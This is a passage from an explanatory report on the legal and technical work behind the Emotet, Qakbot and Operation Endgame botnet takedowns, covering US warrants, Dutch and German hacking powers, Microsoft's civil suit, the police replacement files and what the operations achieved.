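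- **Damage.** Someone must have damaged the computers without authorisation, but the law defines damage as any impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. The agents argued that the malware had impaired them, and they did not have to show that any owner had lost a file.
- **Five or more districts.** The agents estimated locations from internet addresses. Newman named eight districts for Emotet, and the Qakbot agent named ten.

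Almost any botnet of a few thousand machines would meet these conditions. The hard part for police is finding the machines and proving that they are infected, and they can start on this before they control any servers.

The text covers searching, seizing and copying, but does not mention changing anything. Both operations changed software on victims' machines. The Qakbot agent presented the change as part of the search, writing that replacing a module in the malware would let the FBI communicate with the infected computers and search them. The warrant prohibited any alteration of the machines "except as provided" in his affidavit. His argument is somewhat strained, because the uninstaller was mainly meant to cut computers off from the botnet rather than to collect evidence.

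*Additional Considerations Regarding the Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules*, which the US Department of Justice wrote before the rule change took effect, lists freeing victims' computers from a botnet as one of its expected uses. The department also stressed that the change settles only which court may hear an application. Whether a search is lawful still depends on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches and seizures.

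Opponents argued that the rule would weaken that protection. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched, and a warrant for thousands of unnamed computers might not meet that requirement. In 2013 Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge in Texas, had refused to let the government search a single computer at an unknown location, partly because it could not explain how it would find the right computer without searching an innocent person's. Others accepted that the rule might need changing but wanted Congress to decide. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Ted Poe introduced bills to block the change, but the bills failed.

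For botnets, the objection about description has a fairly good answer. The Qakbot warrant covered computers in the United States that had the malware installed and were communicating with its infrastructure. Only infected machines could do that, so the description identified the right computers even though nobody knew who owned them. The objection that police would be searching innocent people's property is harder to dismiss. The Justice Department replied that the law already allows police to search a victim's property, and that it would be strange if they could not search the scene of a crime. But a burglary victim usually knows that the police are in the house, while the owners of Qakbot-infected computers would find out afterwards, if at all. The judge who issued the warrant also heard only the government's side.

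The rules committee's text (US Courts, 2015) requires an officer who searches a computer remotely to make reasonable efforts to inform the owner. The FBI asked to postpone this notice in the Qakbot case. Newman's February 2021 application for Emotet included no such request, presumably because the operation had been public since 27 January.

### Qakbot's last five days in court

The FBI agent swore his affidavit about the infected computers on Monday 21 August 2023. *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2023) is dated the same day, at 11:40 a.m. On Wednesday the FBI applied for the contents of eight rented servers and for the administrators' cryptocurrency. Police took over the botnet on Friday night.

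Wednesday's applications served different purposes. One sought data from hosting companies, which would have ten days from receiving the warrant to hand it over, according to the US Department of Justice. The FBI could not count on having the data by Friday, so the takedown didn't depend on those servers. The application probably had to come first because the administrators might wipe the servers as soon as they lost the botnet. It also asked the companies to coordinate with the FBI if copying the data would interrupt the service, perhaps because an unexplained outage could have warned the customer.

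The money was more urgent. In the US Department of Justice's *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant* (2023), an agent asked to empty 20 cryptocurrency wallets, which are software that stores the secret keys needed to spend the currency. He wrote that the FBI could do this online without help from any company. He added that anyone who has a wallet's recovery phrase can move its contents, and that agents had found files about wallets on an administrator's computer. The details are blacked out, but the FBI very probably had the phrases and could already take the money, though it needed the warrant to do so lawfully.

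The agent asked for a seizure warrant because the administrators could easily have ignored an order not to move the currency. On 22 June 2023, they emptied five of the eleven addresses he described in detail and sent most of the bitcoin to exchanges. Those five had received about 6.3 bitcoin, worth around $164,000 at the August price. The FBI was evidently reading the administrators' computers by then, but seizing the coins in June would have revealed its access. The loss was small compared with what remained, since one other address alone still held 44 bitcoin, worth about $1.1 million.

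### Was approval quick because the evidence already existed?

In the seizure application, the FBI matched fees in the administrators' own payment list to chats in which they worked out their share, to public records of bitcoin transfers, and to victims' reports. In one chat, a partner wrote out a calculation that came to 63.14 bitcoin, and exactly that amount had arrived at an address the administrator had just supplied. The payments ran from December 2021 to April 2023. Agents checked the balances again on 21 August.

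The application also describes an undercover operation from May 2022. Someone using the name "admin" hired an FBI informant to find telephone numbers for ransomware victims. One victim was a Chicago law firm whose network had been infected with Qakbot. An owner of the firm let FBI employees use his identity. The informant passed on a number that led to an undercover agent, who recorded the extortionists' calls. "Admin" paid the informant about $150, which the FBI traced to a group of addresses linked to Qakbot.

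The earliest documented FBI work connected with Qakbot therefore dates from fifteen months before the takedown, four months earlier than the infection counts suggest. The agents may have been pursuing the ransomware gang at the time and recognised the link with Qakbot only later, so it is still unclear when the Qakbot investigation opened.

The judge could probably decide the same day partly because the evidence was ready, but American magistrate judges often decide on warrant applications within hours, in small cases as well as large ones. Courts have also been quick with botnet cases brought by private companies, which have no undercover agents. Preparing something to file took longer than the court's decision, but nobody has published how long agents and prosecutors spent drafting the applications or getting them approved inside the Justice Department.

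The FBI also had far more evidence than Rule 41 required for the infected computers. Copies of the malware, an explanation of what it did and a list of infected addresses in five districts might have been enough for a judge. The FBI needed the administrators' computers mainly for the encryption keys. But the long financial investigation was legally necessary for the wallets, because the agent had to show that the money came from crime.

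### Emotet: a warrant for a file the FBI had not placed

In the Emotet case, foreign police put the replacement file on a server in their own country, and infected American computers downloaded it during an ordinary update. No FBI agent took part in delivering the file. Newman still asked a judge in North Carolina for a warrant "out of an abundance of caution", in case American and foreign officers were considered part of a joint venture.

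The term comes from American case law. The Fourth Amendment does not normally apply to foreign police who act on their own, even if they later share what they find. American courts can apply it when US agents take such a large part in a foreign search that the search becomes a joint one. That was a real possibility with Emotet. FBI officials told CyberScoop that the bureau's embassy representatives had played a big part in the takedown, and called the level of cooperation unprecedented. The computers were also in the United States and belonged to people who had done nothing wrong. Without a warrant, a defendant could have tried to have the resulting evidence excluded from a trial. Investigators could guard against this with a few pages of affidavit.

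The FBI then had to keep renewing its permission, because a warrant of this kind lasts at most fourteen days and infected computers may stay switched off for weeks. By 19 February 2021, when the third warrant expired, only about 2,000 computers in the United States had received the file. Newman applied for a fourth warrant on Monday 22 February. The first three warrants covered only about 25 days of delivery, not the 42 days that three full terms would have covered, so they must have overlapped, or the first must have started before the takedown, or some of them must have been shorter.

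A weekend passed between the third warrant and the application for the fourth. Newman did not mention any pause in delivery, and the FBI did not control the server that held the file. Presumably, any American computer that checked for an update that Saturday still received the file. The renewals protected the FBI legally, but the file could have reached American machines without them.

### Dutch and German hacking powers

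The Emotet takedown depended on a Dutch power that was less than two years old when police used it. Article 126nba of the Dutch Code of Criminal Procedure, which came into force on 1 March 2019 as part of the Computer Crime Act III, allows police to enter a suspect's computer secretly and remotely. A prosecutor gives the order but needs written authorisation from an investigating judge, who checks whether the crime is serious enough and whether the investigation urgently requires the order. An order lasts up to four weeks, and the prosecutor can have it extended.

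How strict the conditions are depends on what police want to do once inside a computer. For a wide range of serious offences, they may enter to identify its user, locate it or install a tap. To copy stored data or make data inaccessible, the offence must carry at least eight years in prison or appear on a list set by government decree. Police who want to take over a botnet must meet at least this stricter condition, because they have to stop its operators' files from working.

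The Dutch Emotet case opened in July 2019, four months after the article came into force. If the criminals had moved their servers to the Netherlands three years earlier, the police could still have tapped or seized them, but would have had no explicit power to hack into them and remain unnoticed. Parliament had debated that power for years before anyone knew the police would need it for Emotet.

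The power did not reach servers in Russia, so the servers' move to the Netherlands in September 2020 changed what police could do legally as well as technically. The move also limited the conflict with other countries' laws, because police had to change a file only on a server in their own territory. Changing that file still altered computers in dozens of countries, and not all of those countries' judges had been asked. The FBI got its own warrant, which suggests that it did not think the server's location fully settled the legal question.

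The same problem is clearer in German law. Section 100b of the Code of Criminal Procedure permits a covert "online search" of a computer in investigations of certain especially serious crimes. A panel of judges at a regional court must approve the search, normally for no more than a month at a time. Investigators may search another person's computer if they have grounds to believe that the suspect is using it, which could cover a machine in a botnet. But they may make only those changes that are essential for collecting the data, and must undo them at the end as far as technically possible. A replacement file is meant to make a lasting change, so a prosecutor who relied on this power to deliver one would have to argue that cutting off the operators was necessary to secure the evidence.

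The alternative is to treat the removal of malware as preventing danger rather than prosecuting a crime. But in Germany preventing danger is mainly a task for the police of the sixteen states, and the BKA's own powers in this area are largely limited to international terrorism, so it may be the wrong agency. If the purpose is instead to gather evidence, the permanent change to the computer still needs a justification. Most owners would probably be glad to lose Emotet, but that alone can't justify the change, because it would set no clear limit on what else police may alter.

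### Eurojust and joint investigation teams

Each country's national powers authorize only its own part of an operation. Prosecutors need formal agreements with each other to move evidence across borders and to carry out arrests and seizures at the same time. For the first Endgame round, Eurojust helped national authorities prepare European Arrest Warrants, European Investigation Orders and requests for mutual legal assistance. During the action, it ran a coordination centre at its headquarters in The Hague, from which prosecutors could manage the simultaneous steps in every country.

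An error in this legal work can ruin an operation. If police in one country start seizing servers before a court in another has approved its search, suspects in the second country have time to destroy their computers. If prosecutors obtain evidence through the wrong procedure, a defence lawyer may later get it thrown out. Eurojust also reported that investigators already had permission to seize one main suspect's cryptocurrency as soon as they could. They had linked that suspect to at least €69 million in earnings.

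Two or more countries can go beyond coordination by signing an agreement to form a joint investigation team, which works on a case for a fixed period. Team members can then share what they find without a new formal request for every server or document. This suits botnet investigations, since each server tends to lead to others abroad. The countries have to negotiate the agreement first, so a team helps most in long investigations. Eurojust's account of the first Endgame round mentions no such team, and the documents it lists are the ones prosecutors use when they need separate requests.

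### How long cross-border evidence may take

Official deadlines give a rough idea of how much lead time the formal requests could take. The deadlines for the two European instruments below come from the 2014 directive on the European Investigation Order and the 2023 e-Evidence Regulation.

| Route | Who has to answer | Ordinary deadline | Urgent deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Authorities in the other country | Usually none | Usually none |
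| European Investigation Order | Authorities in another EU country | 30 days to accept, which they can extend by 30, then 90 days to carry it out | 24 hours, where practicable, to decide on preserving evidence |
| European Production Order under the e-Evidence Regulation | The company that holds the data | 10 days | 8 hours |
| American warrant to a hosting company, as in the Qakbot case | The company that holds the data | 10 days | None in the application |

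Under an investigation order, a country that uses its full ordinary time answers after about four months. Suppose German investigators found a server in France that led to one in the Netherlands, which led to one in Austria. Three such requests made in sequence could take a year without anyone missing a deadline. Emotet's infrastructure changed constantly, so the third server might be gone by the time permission arrived. In practice, investigators ask for several things at once, and colleagues can answer much faster, especially when they are working on the same case. Still, slow requests could explain a noticeable part of the 29 months spent preparing the Emotet takedown.

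The European Investigation Order did not cover half of the eight countries that Eurojust lists for the first Endgame round. Denmark does not take part in the order, and the United States, the United Kingdom and Ukraine are outside the EU. Prosecutors needed other legal routes for these four countries.

The e-Evidence Regulation is a bigger change because orders no longer have to go through a foreign authority first. A prosecutor or judge in one EU country can send an order directly to a company that offers services in the EU, or to its legal representative in another member state. For the more sensitive kinds of data, a judge has to issue or approve the order, and the company's host country usually receives a copy and can object. By its terms, the regulation applies from 18 August 2026, which is too late for any of the three takedowns.

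The eight-hour deadline applies only in emergencies, which are narrowly defined as imminent threats to someone's life, physical integrity or safety, or to critical infrastructure whose failure would create such a threat. A loader about to let ransomware into a hospital could qualify, but one stealing passwords from office workers probably would not, and police would have to wait the ordinary ten days.

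Obtaining data within eight hours would not have solved the main problems in the Emotet and Qakbot cases. The regulation lets police obtain data that a company has already stored, such as a customer's details or a copy of a server. It does not let them tap a server, break into it or change a file on it. It also does not help when the server is in a country that ignores requests, or when it is a victim's computer being used as a relay without the victim's knowledge.

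### Microsoft's civil suit against Amadey and StealC

A company can also go to court itself. Microsoft has brought about 40 such cases since 2008, and in June 2026 it sued the people behind StealC and Amadey, the two malware services that police hit in the Endgame round of the same month. The docket in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) allows a precise chronology, which none of the police investigations does:

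- **10 June:** Microsoft filed a sealed complaint in Miami against five unknown defendants, "John Does 1 to 5".
- **11 June:** The court sealed the case and issued a temporary restraining order.
- **24 June:** Microsoft made the case public, on the day that police announced their action.
- **25 June:** The court modified the restraining order.
- **7 July:** The court replaced it with a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends.

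Microsoft asked for an order directed mainly at companies that run and sell internet domain names, requiring them to disable the criminals' domains or transfer them to Microsoft, and to preserve what was on them. It did not need a search warrant because it was not asking to search anything. It had to persuade the judge that the defendants were probably breaking the law, that they were harming the company and its customers, and that waiting for a hearing would let the harm continue. The defendants would learn of the suit afterwards electronically, including through a public web page. If they did not answer within 21 days, Microsoft could ask to win by default.

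Unusually, the lawyers used the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), an American law against organised crime that also allows private parties to sue. Amadey and StealC had separate developers, which would normally suggest two cases, but their shared infrastructure let the lawyers treat them as parts of one conspiracy. According to Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026), Copilot and other AI tools cut malware analysis from hours or days to minutes. That figure applies to individual pieces of analysis, not the whole investigation, and nobody outside the company seems to have tested it.

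Google had already used RICO, together with the federal computer fraud law, in 2025 against the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices, according to *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). Microsoft's innovation was to apply RICO to two separately developed products at once.

Courts have acted quickly in cases like these. Microsoft got its restraining order against Amadey and StealC in a day. In May 2026 it waited three days for an order against Fox Tempest, a service that helped criminals disguise ransomware as legitimate software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Takes Down Fox Tempest for Providing Ransomware-Enabling Signing Tool*. The Amadey and StealC case stayed sealed for almost two weeks after the order, much longer than the wait for the court. Police and companies in several countries were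 preparing to act together, which probably explains most of the delay. American rules also normally limit a restraining order granted without a hearing to fourteen days, and Microsoft went public on the thirteenth day.

This speed has drawbacks. The judge hears only the company, since the defendants are anonymous and unlikely to appear. An innocent customer whose website shares a domain or server with the criminals may not find out until the site stops working. A later hearing lets people object, but by then the domains have changed hands. A company also chooses cases that serve its own interests, which will not always match the public's.

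Unlike police powers, a civil order does not let Microsoft break into a foreign server, put its own file on victims' computers or arrest anyone, and it works best against companies that an American court can reach. Digital Watch's *Microsoft obtains UK and US court orders to disable cybercrime infrastructure* described a case against the hosting service RedVDS as Microsoft's first major civil action of this kind outside the United States. StealC's customers had control panels on servers in many places, and police seized those under their own powers. The suit added a quick way to take away domain names. It would have achieved much less against Qakbot, whose infected machines contacted numerical IP addresses instead of domain names.

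## Building the replacement file and acting at the same moment

Court orders allowed police to change software on infected computers, but police still had to write the replacement, test it and get it onto the machines before the botnet's operators could respond. They also had to cut off servers in several countries at about the same time, because a single server left running might let the operators recover.

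### Qakbot: the relays first, then the other machines

The FBI's affidavit of 21 August 2023, which the US Department of Justice released, sets out the plan against Qakbot in four steps:

1. The FBI identifies which infected computers are serving as Tier 1 relays at that moment.
2. An FBI computer contacts each relay, using commands built into Qakbot and the botnet's own encryption keys. It tells the relay to install a new version of the module that makes it a relay. The FBI's version contains a new key, so the operators can no longer communicate with that computer.
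3. The FBI tells the relays to send their traffic to an FBI server instead of the operators' Tier 2 servers.
4. The other infected computers go on contacting the same relays every one to four minutes. The FBI server now answers them and tells them to download a second file, the uninstaller.

The order of the steps mattered because, if the FBI had redirected the relays before changing their key, the operators could probably have sent them a command to switch back. The FBI itself had to reach only the relays, since every other infected computer would contact the FBI within minutes.

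The FBI had therefore written two pieces of software, the relay module and the uninstaller. The agent told the court that the bureau had tested both extensively and reviewed their source code to make sure that they worked and did not affect other files or services on the computer. He did not say how long the testing took or how many kinds of computer it covered, and the judge had only his word for the result.

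The affidavit sets out the FBI's plan, and Secureworks' *Law Enforcement Takes Down Qakbot* (2023) describes what the company's researchers saw when it was carried out. They had long been watching Qakbot's servers, and at 23:27 UTC on 25 August they detected the botnet starting to send infected machines a program that shut Qakbot down. That was 1:27 on Saturday morning in the Netherlands and late Friday afternoon in Los Angeles. It is the only public clock time for the start of any of these takedowns, though the action may have begun slightly before the researchers detected it.

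The FBI's program stopped Qakbot with one of Qakbot's own commands. Parts of Qakbot run inside different programs on a computer and exchange messages through a named pipe, a Windows channel for communication between programs. Qakbot accepts seven commands through the pipe, one of which tells it to stop. The pipe has a different name on each computer, so the FBI's program worked out the name before sending the command.

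Qakbot's way of avoiding detection also made the FBI's program more effective. Malware often leaves as few traces as possible, and Qakbot set itself to run at the next startup only when it detected that the user was shutting the computer down. Once the FBI's program had stopped it, Qakbot could not detect the shutdown, so it did not come back when the computer restarted.

"Uninstaller" therefore slightly overstates what the code did. Shadowserver lists the deletion of Qakbot from victims' computers among the results, but the code that Secureworks analysed stopped the malware and kept it from restarting, and Secureworks doesn't mention any deletion of files. The difference matters little to the computer's owner as long as nothing starts the old file again. The FBI's method was probably also safer, because a program that searches a stranger's computer for files to delete can go wrong in more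 ways. Neither of the FBI's files affected other malware that had arrived through Qakbot, so a computer could be freed from Qakbot that night and still have ransomware on it.

At about the same time, Secureworks saw the operators' servers stop responding and new ones replace some of them. Infected machines would have ignored the new servers if they had no certificate for signing messages, so the police had evidently obtained one as well as the encryption keys. Dutch police took 22 servers offline, and the authorities took down another eight in Germany and six in France, according to NL Times' *International operation dismantles Qakbot malware* (2023). Police thus changed the relays' software while they removed the servers behind them.

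### Emotet: a replacement file with a date in it

Emotet's infected machines collected their updates from the main servers, so police could replace the operators' update with their own file and wait for the machines to download it, without having to send commands to any of them.

The malware analysts Hasherezade and Segura (2021) analysed the file within days and described how it worked in *Cleaning up after Emotet*. When the file started, it checked whether 25 April 2021 had passed. If so, it removed the two kinds of entry that Emotet used to start with Windows and then shut itself down. If not, it kept checking the date in the background while it unpacked and ran a second program that closely resembled ordinary Emotet. This program installed itself under a random name, as Emotet always had, and contacted a control server that now belonged to the police.

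So for three months the police in effect ran their own version of Emotet. The close resemblance also suggests that they adapted the criminals' software, which would have taken much less time than writing a new program. Dutch police entered the main servers in December 2020 and the file was ready by 26 January, so the work took at most eight weeks if it began after the break-in. But it could have begun much earlier, because the BKA had been analysing Emotet's code since the start of its investigation.

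SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reported that the removal took place at 1 p.m. on Sunday 25 April by each computer's own clock. A computer that was off at the time would have removed Emotet when it was next switched on.

Asked about the three-month wait, the BKA pointed to its January statement, which said that police needed to identify the affected systems to secure evidence and let their owners clean them fully. Hasherezade and Segura suggested a related reason, that system administrators needed time to check their machines for other infections. This makes sense for a loader, because Emotet on an office computer is a sign that someone may also have installed TrickBot or ransomware there, and an administrator who never sees Emotet may never look for them. The disadvantage is that the malware stayed active on people's computers for three months,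 and their safety depended on the police keeping control of the servers it contacted. With Qakbot, the FBI instead recorded each computer's address as it delivered the uninstaller and did not keep the malware running.

The Emotet file also contained a syntax error in the code that should have moved a file to Windows' temporary folder (DomainTools, 2021). The error seems to have done no harm. The criminals' original program stayed on the computer anyway, in quarantine, according to Bertram, the Frankfurt prosecutor. Nine days before the removal, the BKA had published a search pattern that administrators could use to find what was left. But the testing was worth the time, because the police still missed this error in a file for tens of thousands of computers, and a similar one in the removal code could have deleted something that Windows needed.

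Several reports overstated how many computers removed Emotet in April. SecurityWeek (2021) put the number at roughly one million, as did WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021). The BKA reported that more than 50,000 systems had been redirected to police servers. The million figure probably comes from the Dutch police, who said in January that Emotet had infected more than a million computers. Only computers that had received the police file could remove Emotet on the set date, so the BKA's figure is much closer to the number cleaned.

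WaterISAC also passed on some doubt about whether the removal included computers in the United States. Newman's affidavit, the basis for the American part of the operation, describes the new keys and server list but does not mention a removal or a date. If American computers received the same version as the others, they would also have removed Emotet on 25 April, about seven weeks after the last warrant he is known to have requested would have expired.

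### What Dutch and German police each did

News reports often credit the replacement file to one country. BleepingComputer, a news site that Hasherezade and Segura cite, reported that Germany's BKA was the foreign agency that put the file on Emotet's servers. The Dutch police describe this work as their own operation, LadyBird. The official accounts are mostly consistent once the work is divided into parts.

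According to a statement by Dutch police and prosecutors, relayed by PrivacyWeb, Dutch police broke into the two main servers in the Netherlands, and the update was on those servers. Newman wrote that the foreign agency, which he did not name, had replaced the file on servers in its own jurisdiction. That description fits the Dutch police much better than the BKA. The Dutch investigators told Computable that their hacking team locked the suspects out of the servers and then put the updates there for the infected machines to collect.

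The Dutch team said it built the new control servers together with Germany. The BKA said it had arranged for the malware to be quarantined and its settings changed, so that infected machines contacted only servers set up to preserve evidence. Europol confirmed to SearchSecurity that the BKA also led the removal in April. The BKA was therefore responsible for much of what the file did. It may also have written the file, but neither country has said so.

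German prosecutors also had a legal role in the Dutch work. They sent requests for assistance to the Netherlands, Ukraine and Lithuania, and drafted them with colleagues there because the countries' laws differed in what they allowed. Bertram listed the new Dutch hacking power among the measures they had to take into account. Both countries can fairly claim credit for the takeover, because the Dutch police had the access and the power to use it, and the Germans had asked for help with a case they had started eleven months before the Dutch opened theirs.

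### Why servers in several countries had to go together

If police seize servers in Germany on Monday and in the Netherlands on Tuesday, the operators can use the Dutch servers on Monday night to send every machine a new list of servers. The police then have to map the network again, and the operators now know that someone is after them. According to the Dutch statement, police acted in all the countries at once to prevent the group from rebuilding the network.

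Acting against Emotet at the same moment took a lot of organisation. On 26 January 2021, German police seized 17 servers in Germany, and police in the Netherlands, Lithuania and Ukraine seized others at Germany's request, according to BornCity's report on the German announcement. In Ukraine, police searched the premises of one suspect and two witnesses. The countries coordinated the day from operations centres at Europol and Eurojust, with some colleagues present and others on video because of the pandemic.

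The number of servers depends on which kinds one counts. WeLiveSecurity's *Emotet botnet disrupted in global operation* (2021) reports a figure from Britain's National Crime Agency of about 700 servers taken offline. Only about a hundred of these can have been active Tier 1 relays. The rest presumably did other work, such as sending spam or infecting new victims.

The relays kept changing until the last day, so a court order that named particular servers could have been out of date by the morning of the action. The Frankfurt prosecutors therefore obtained what Bertram called a "hybrid" order, which combined seizure with technical measures and also covered servers that investigators discovered later.

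### Blocking the servers police could not reach

Even so, some relays were in countries where police could not act in time, or at all. Some hosting companies may also have had ties to criminals, so that a legal request would have warned the operators. Police asked the companies that carry internet traffic for help with these servers.

Team Cymru, a company that tracks malicious servers, reports in *Taking Down Emotet* (2021) that someone phoned about two weeks before the action to ask whether network operators would block the relays that police were not going to take over. If they did, an infected machine would work through its list of up to 100 relays until it reached one that police had seized.

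Team Cymru combined its own list of relays with lists from one other source and from Cryptolaemus, the volunteer group that had helped the Dutch police. It checked the result and gave it to the network operators. The operators had reasons to refuse, because blocking the wrong address can cut off innocent customers, and a network that acts without a court order may be liable for the damage. Even a correct block could make an innocent company's website unreachable, since Emotet's relays were mostly hacked web servers. The Team Cymru employee who had taken the call expected about 65 percent of the operators to help, but all except two of those that joined the calls took part. One declined because it wanted legal paperwork, and the other was willing but had frozen all changes to its network during the pandemic.

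On the day of the action, the number of working relays that Team Cymru could find fell from more than 100 to zero "in a really short timeframe", though it gave no exact times. KrebsOnSecurity's *International Action Targets Emotet Crimeware* (2021) reported slightly different figures from Roman Hüssy, who ran a public list of botnet servers. He had counted 98 active servers before 25 January and still listed 20 after the action. Both counts may be right, because Team Cymru counted only servers that answered the way Emotet's did. Seized servers no longer did so, and some of Hüssy's 20 may have been under police control.

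The blocking took about two weeks, and is one of the few parts of the preparation whose length is known. But Team Cymru already knew many of the people it had to persuade, and other specialists had been collecting the relays' addresses for years.

### How much an hour's delay could cost

Police had little time to seize all of a botnet's servers. Suppose they seized them one after another over an hour. The operators could notice the first seizure and use a server they still controlled to send infected machines a new list of servers that police didn't know about. Each machine would need to make contact only once to receive the list. An Emotet machine contacted the botnet about every 15 minutes, so it would have about four chances in that hour. A Qakbot machine made contact every one to four minutes, so it would have between 15 and 60.

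This depends on several assumptions:

- The machine stays switched on and online for the whole hour.
- Each attempt reaches a relay that still leads to a server the operators control.
- The operators react immediately and have new servers ready.
- The machine accepts new instructions whenever it makes contact, not only at set update times.

All of these favour the operators, so the numbers are upper limits. In practice, operators may be asleep and some relays would already be gone.

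The same calculation can be used to work out how fast police would have to act. If machines make contact at evenly spread times, the share that gets through is the time the operators have left after they react, divided by the interval between contacts. If the time left is longer than the interval, every machine gets through.

| Time the operators have left after reacting | Emotet, every 15 minutes | Qakbot, every 4 minutes | Qakbot, every minute |
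|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7% of machines | 25% of machines | All, once |
| 5 minutes | 33% of machines | All, at least once | All, 5 times |
| 60 minutes | All, 4 times | All, 15 times | All, 60 times |

If Qakbot's operators had been watching and ready, carrying out the seizures in five minutes instead of an hour would hardly have helped. Police in several countries can't reliably shut down servers within the same minute, so they needed to take away the operators' means of sending instructions before the operators understood what was happening. The FBI did this by changing the relays' key, and the Dutch police did it by locking the operators out of two of Emotet's three main servers. The seizures elsewhere then had to deal only with what the operators still controlled. James Shank of Team Cymru made a similar point in a newsletter to which Aaron Schaffer contributed, saying that if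 the number of working relays drops to zero and stays there, the infections are isolated and the botnet is dead.

No public record shows whether the operators of either botnet tried to fight back during the action. The FBI would have had to change Qakbot's relays one by one or in batches, and the relays it had not yet changed would still have worked for the operators. Nobody has said how many relays there were or how long the change took.

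### Emotet's file after three and a half weeks

The police cut Emotet's control channels within a day, but the replacement file spread much more slowly. By 19 February 2021, about 2,000 computers in the United States had received it, according to Newman. The police had counted more than 45,000 infected American addresses. On those figures, the file had reached fewer than one in twenty after 24 days, even though a working machine would normally have contacted the botnet about 96 times a day.

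Slow delivery alone can't explain such a large gap. Most machines that were switched on and able to reach a police-controlled server should have done so in the first few days. There are several possible reasons why so many did not:

- The 45,000 may be too high. Newman said that these computers appeared to be still infected, but the count came from addresses collected since April 2020, so it probably includes some machines that their owners had since cleaned and counts some others twice.
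- Some computers may have stayed off for weeks, for example in offices that were closed during the pandemic.
- Company firewalls may have blocked the traffic. Specialists published the addresses of Emotet's relays so that companies could do exactly this.
- Some machines may have had no way left to reach the file. If a machine's list contained only relays that networks had blocked or that had gone offline, it could not contact the criminals or the police.

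The last possibility, a side effect of the blocking, would have left those computers with the old malware but no one to control them. That is much better than 43,000 machines still controlled by criminals. The computers could have become dangerous again only if the operators had regained one of the addresses on their old lists.

The worldwide figures show a similar gap, between the 1.6 million infections counted over nearly ten months and the BKA's 50,000 redirected systems. The BKA's figure dates from April, so the extra weeks did not bring in many more systems.

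"Hours-long" therefore reasonably describes how quickly the operators lost control, but not the whole clean-up. No comparable delivery figures are public for Qakbot. Its machines made contact more often, and their owners may have been quicker or slower to switch them on.

### Trickbot in 2020 and Endgame in 2024

Two actions against TrickBot in 2020, shortly before the Emotet takedown, show what can happen when the operators keep part of their network. Microsoft led an operation against TrickBot's infrastructure with partners including the technology company NTT, according to NTT's *Emotet disruption Europol counterattack*. US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber operations command, targeted it at around the same time. Neither action fully dismantled the botnet, which KrebsOnSecurity reported was still running in January 2021.

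The comparison with Emotet is not exact, because the two 2020 operations against TrickBot used different means and perhaps had more limited aims. Attacking TrickBot's servers also could not stop Emotet, which was still active and installed TrickBot on new computers for a fee. Even if TrickBot's operators had lost every infected machine, they could have bought access to more.

This is a good argument for attacking several loaders together, as police did in May 2024 in the first round of Operation Endgame. Trickbot was by then one of its six target malware families. Security Management reported that the Dutch police presented the operation as a joining of forces after the Emotet and Qakbot takedowns, and that only remnants of the Bumblebee botnet were left to take down.

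Besides the four arrests and 16 searches, the authorities issued eight summonses over the action days, Computable reported. Police took down or disrupted more than 100 servers and took control of more than 2,000 internet domains, according to Europol. Six countries led the work, and police acted in eight more, including Portugal and Armenia.

Endgame could take two or three days because it did not have to cut off every botnet at once. A single botnet's servers have to be taken down together, since any server left running might send new instructions to the infected machines. SmokeLoader's machines could not get instructions from IcedID's servers, so seizing the two sets of servers a few hours apart would not have let either botnet recover through the other. The danger was that suspects would warn each other, since some had worked together on Emotet and news of one arrest could have led another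 to wipe a computer or move a server. The searches and arrests therefore had to be close together, but probably not as close as the seizures of a single botnet's servers.

Police have since taken even more time when the target made that possible. In June 2026, the Netherlands, Canada, the United States and Germany spent a joint action week on SocGholish, a botnet that used hacked WordPress websites. They took down 106 servers and domains and cleaned 14,971 websites, according to the Dutch police. Taking over the domain names disabled the botnet, and police could do the slower work of cleaning the websites alongside it.

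## What the takedowns achieved and how long it lasted

The operators of Emotet and Qakbot lost control of their botnets within about a day. Police also want a takedown to clean infected computers, lead to arrests or seizures of money, and reduce crime afterwards. An operation can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others.

| Operation | Control lost | Machines cleaned | Money and people | Crime afterwards |
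|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | Within a day | More than 50,000 systems redirected, with removal set for 25 April 2021 | Search of one suspect's premises in Ukraine | Emotet back in under ten months |
| Qakbot | In one night | Not public | $8.6 million seized, no arrests announced | Group still active within weeks, new version within four months |
| Endgame, May 2024 | Over two or three days | Not public | Four arrests | Two of the six families targeted again a year later |

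Reports on Qakbot often conflate these results. Sophos, which now owns Secureworks, reports that authorities identified over 700,000 infected computers during the takedown. But that figure is the FBI's earlier count of infections, and the uninstaller may have reached far fewer computers. The $8.6 million seized is about 15 percent of the $58 million in ransoms linked to the botnet. But Qakbot's administrators kept only part of each ransom, so they may have lost a much larger share of their earnings.

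The effect on later crime is the hardest of these to measure, because nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without the takedown. Even so, each week without new Qakbot infections probably spared some companies an attack, unless the same gangs got in another way. In attacks that Secureworks investigated in November 2022, criminals went from a Qakbot infection to stealing data and deploying Black Basta ransomware within 24 hours.

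### Emotet came back through TrickBot

Emotet stayed down for a little under ten months. On 14 November 2021, the German security company G DATA noticed a new version of Emotet being downloaded by TrickBot onto computers that TrickBot had already infected. For years before the takedown, Emotet had installed TrickBot on its victims' machines. Spam emails carrying the new version of Emotet followed within days.

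The operators had to rebuild the botnet by infecting computers again, and they changed the encryption, so the keys that police had obtained did not work on the new version. By March 2022 the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines, far fewer than the 1.6 million that police had counted before the takedown, though the two counts used different methods and periods. The rebuilt botnet was active on and off into 2023.

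The technical part of the takedown therefore held. But at least some of the people who could write and run Emotet were still free, and they could reach new victims through a loader that two operations in 2020 had failed to dismantle.

The German investigation took 29 months, and Emotet was gone for only ten. The investigation also produced evidence about people, some of whom became suspects in Operation Endgame.

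### Qakbot's operators carried on without the botnet

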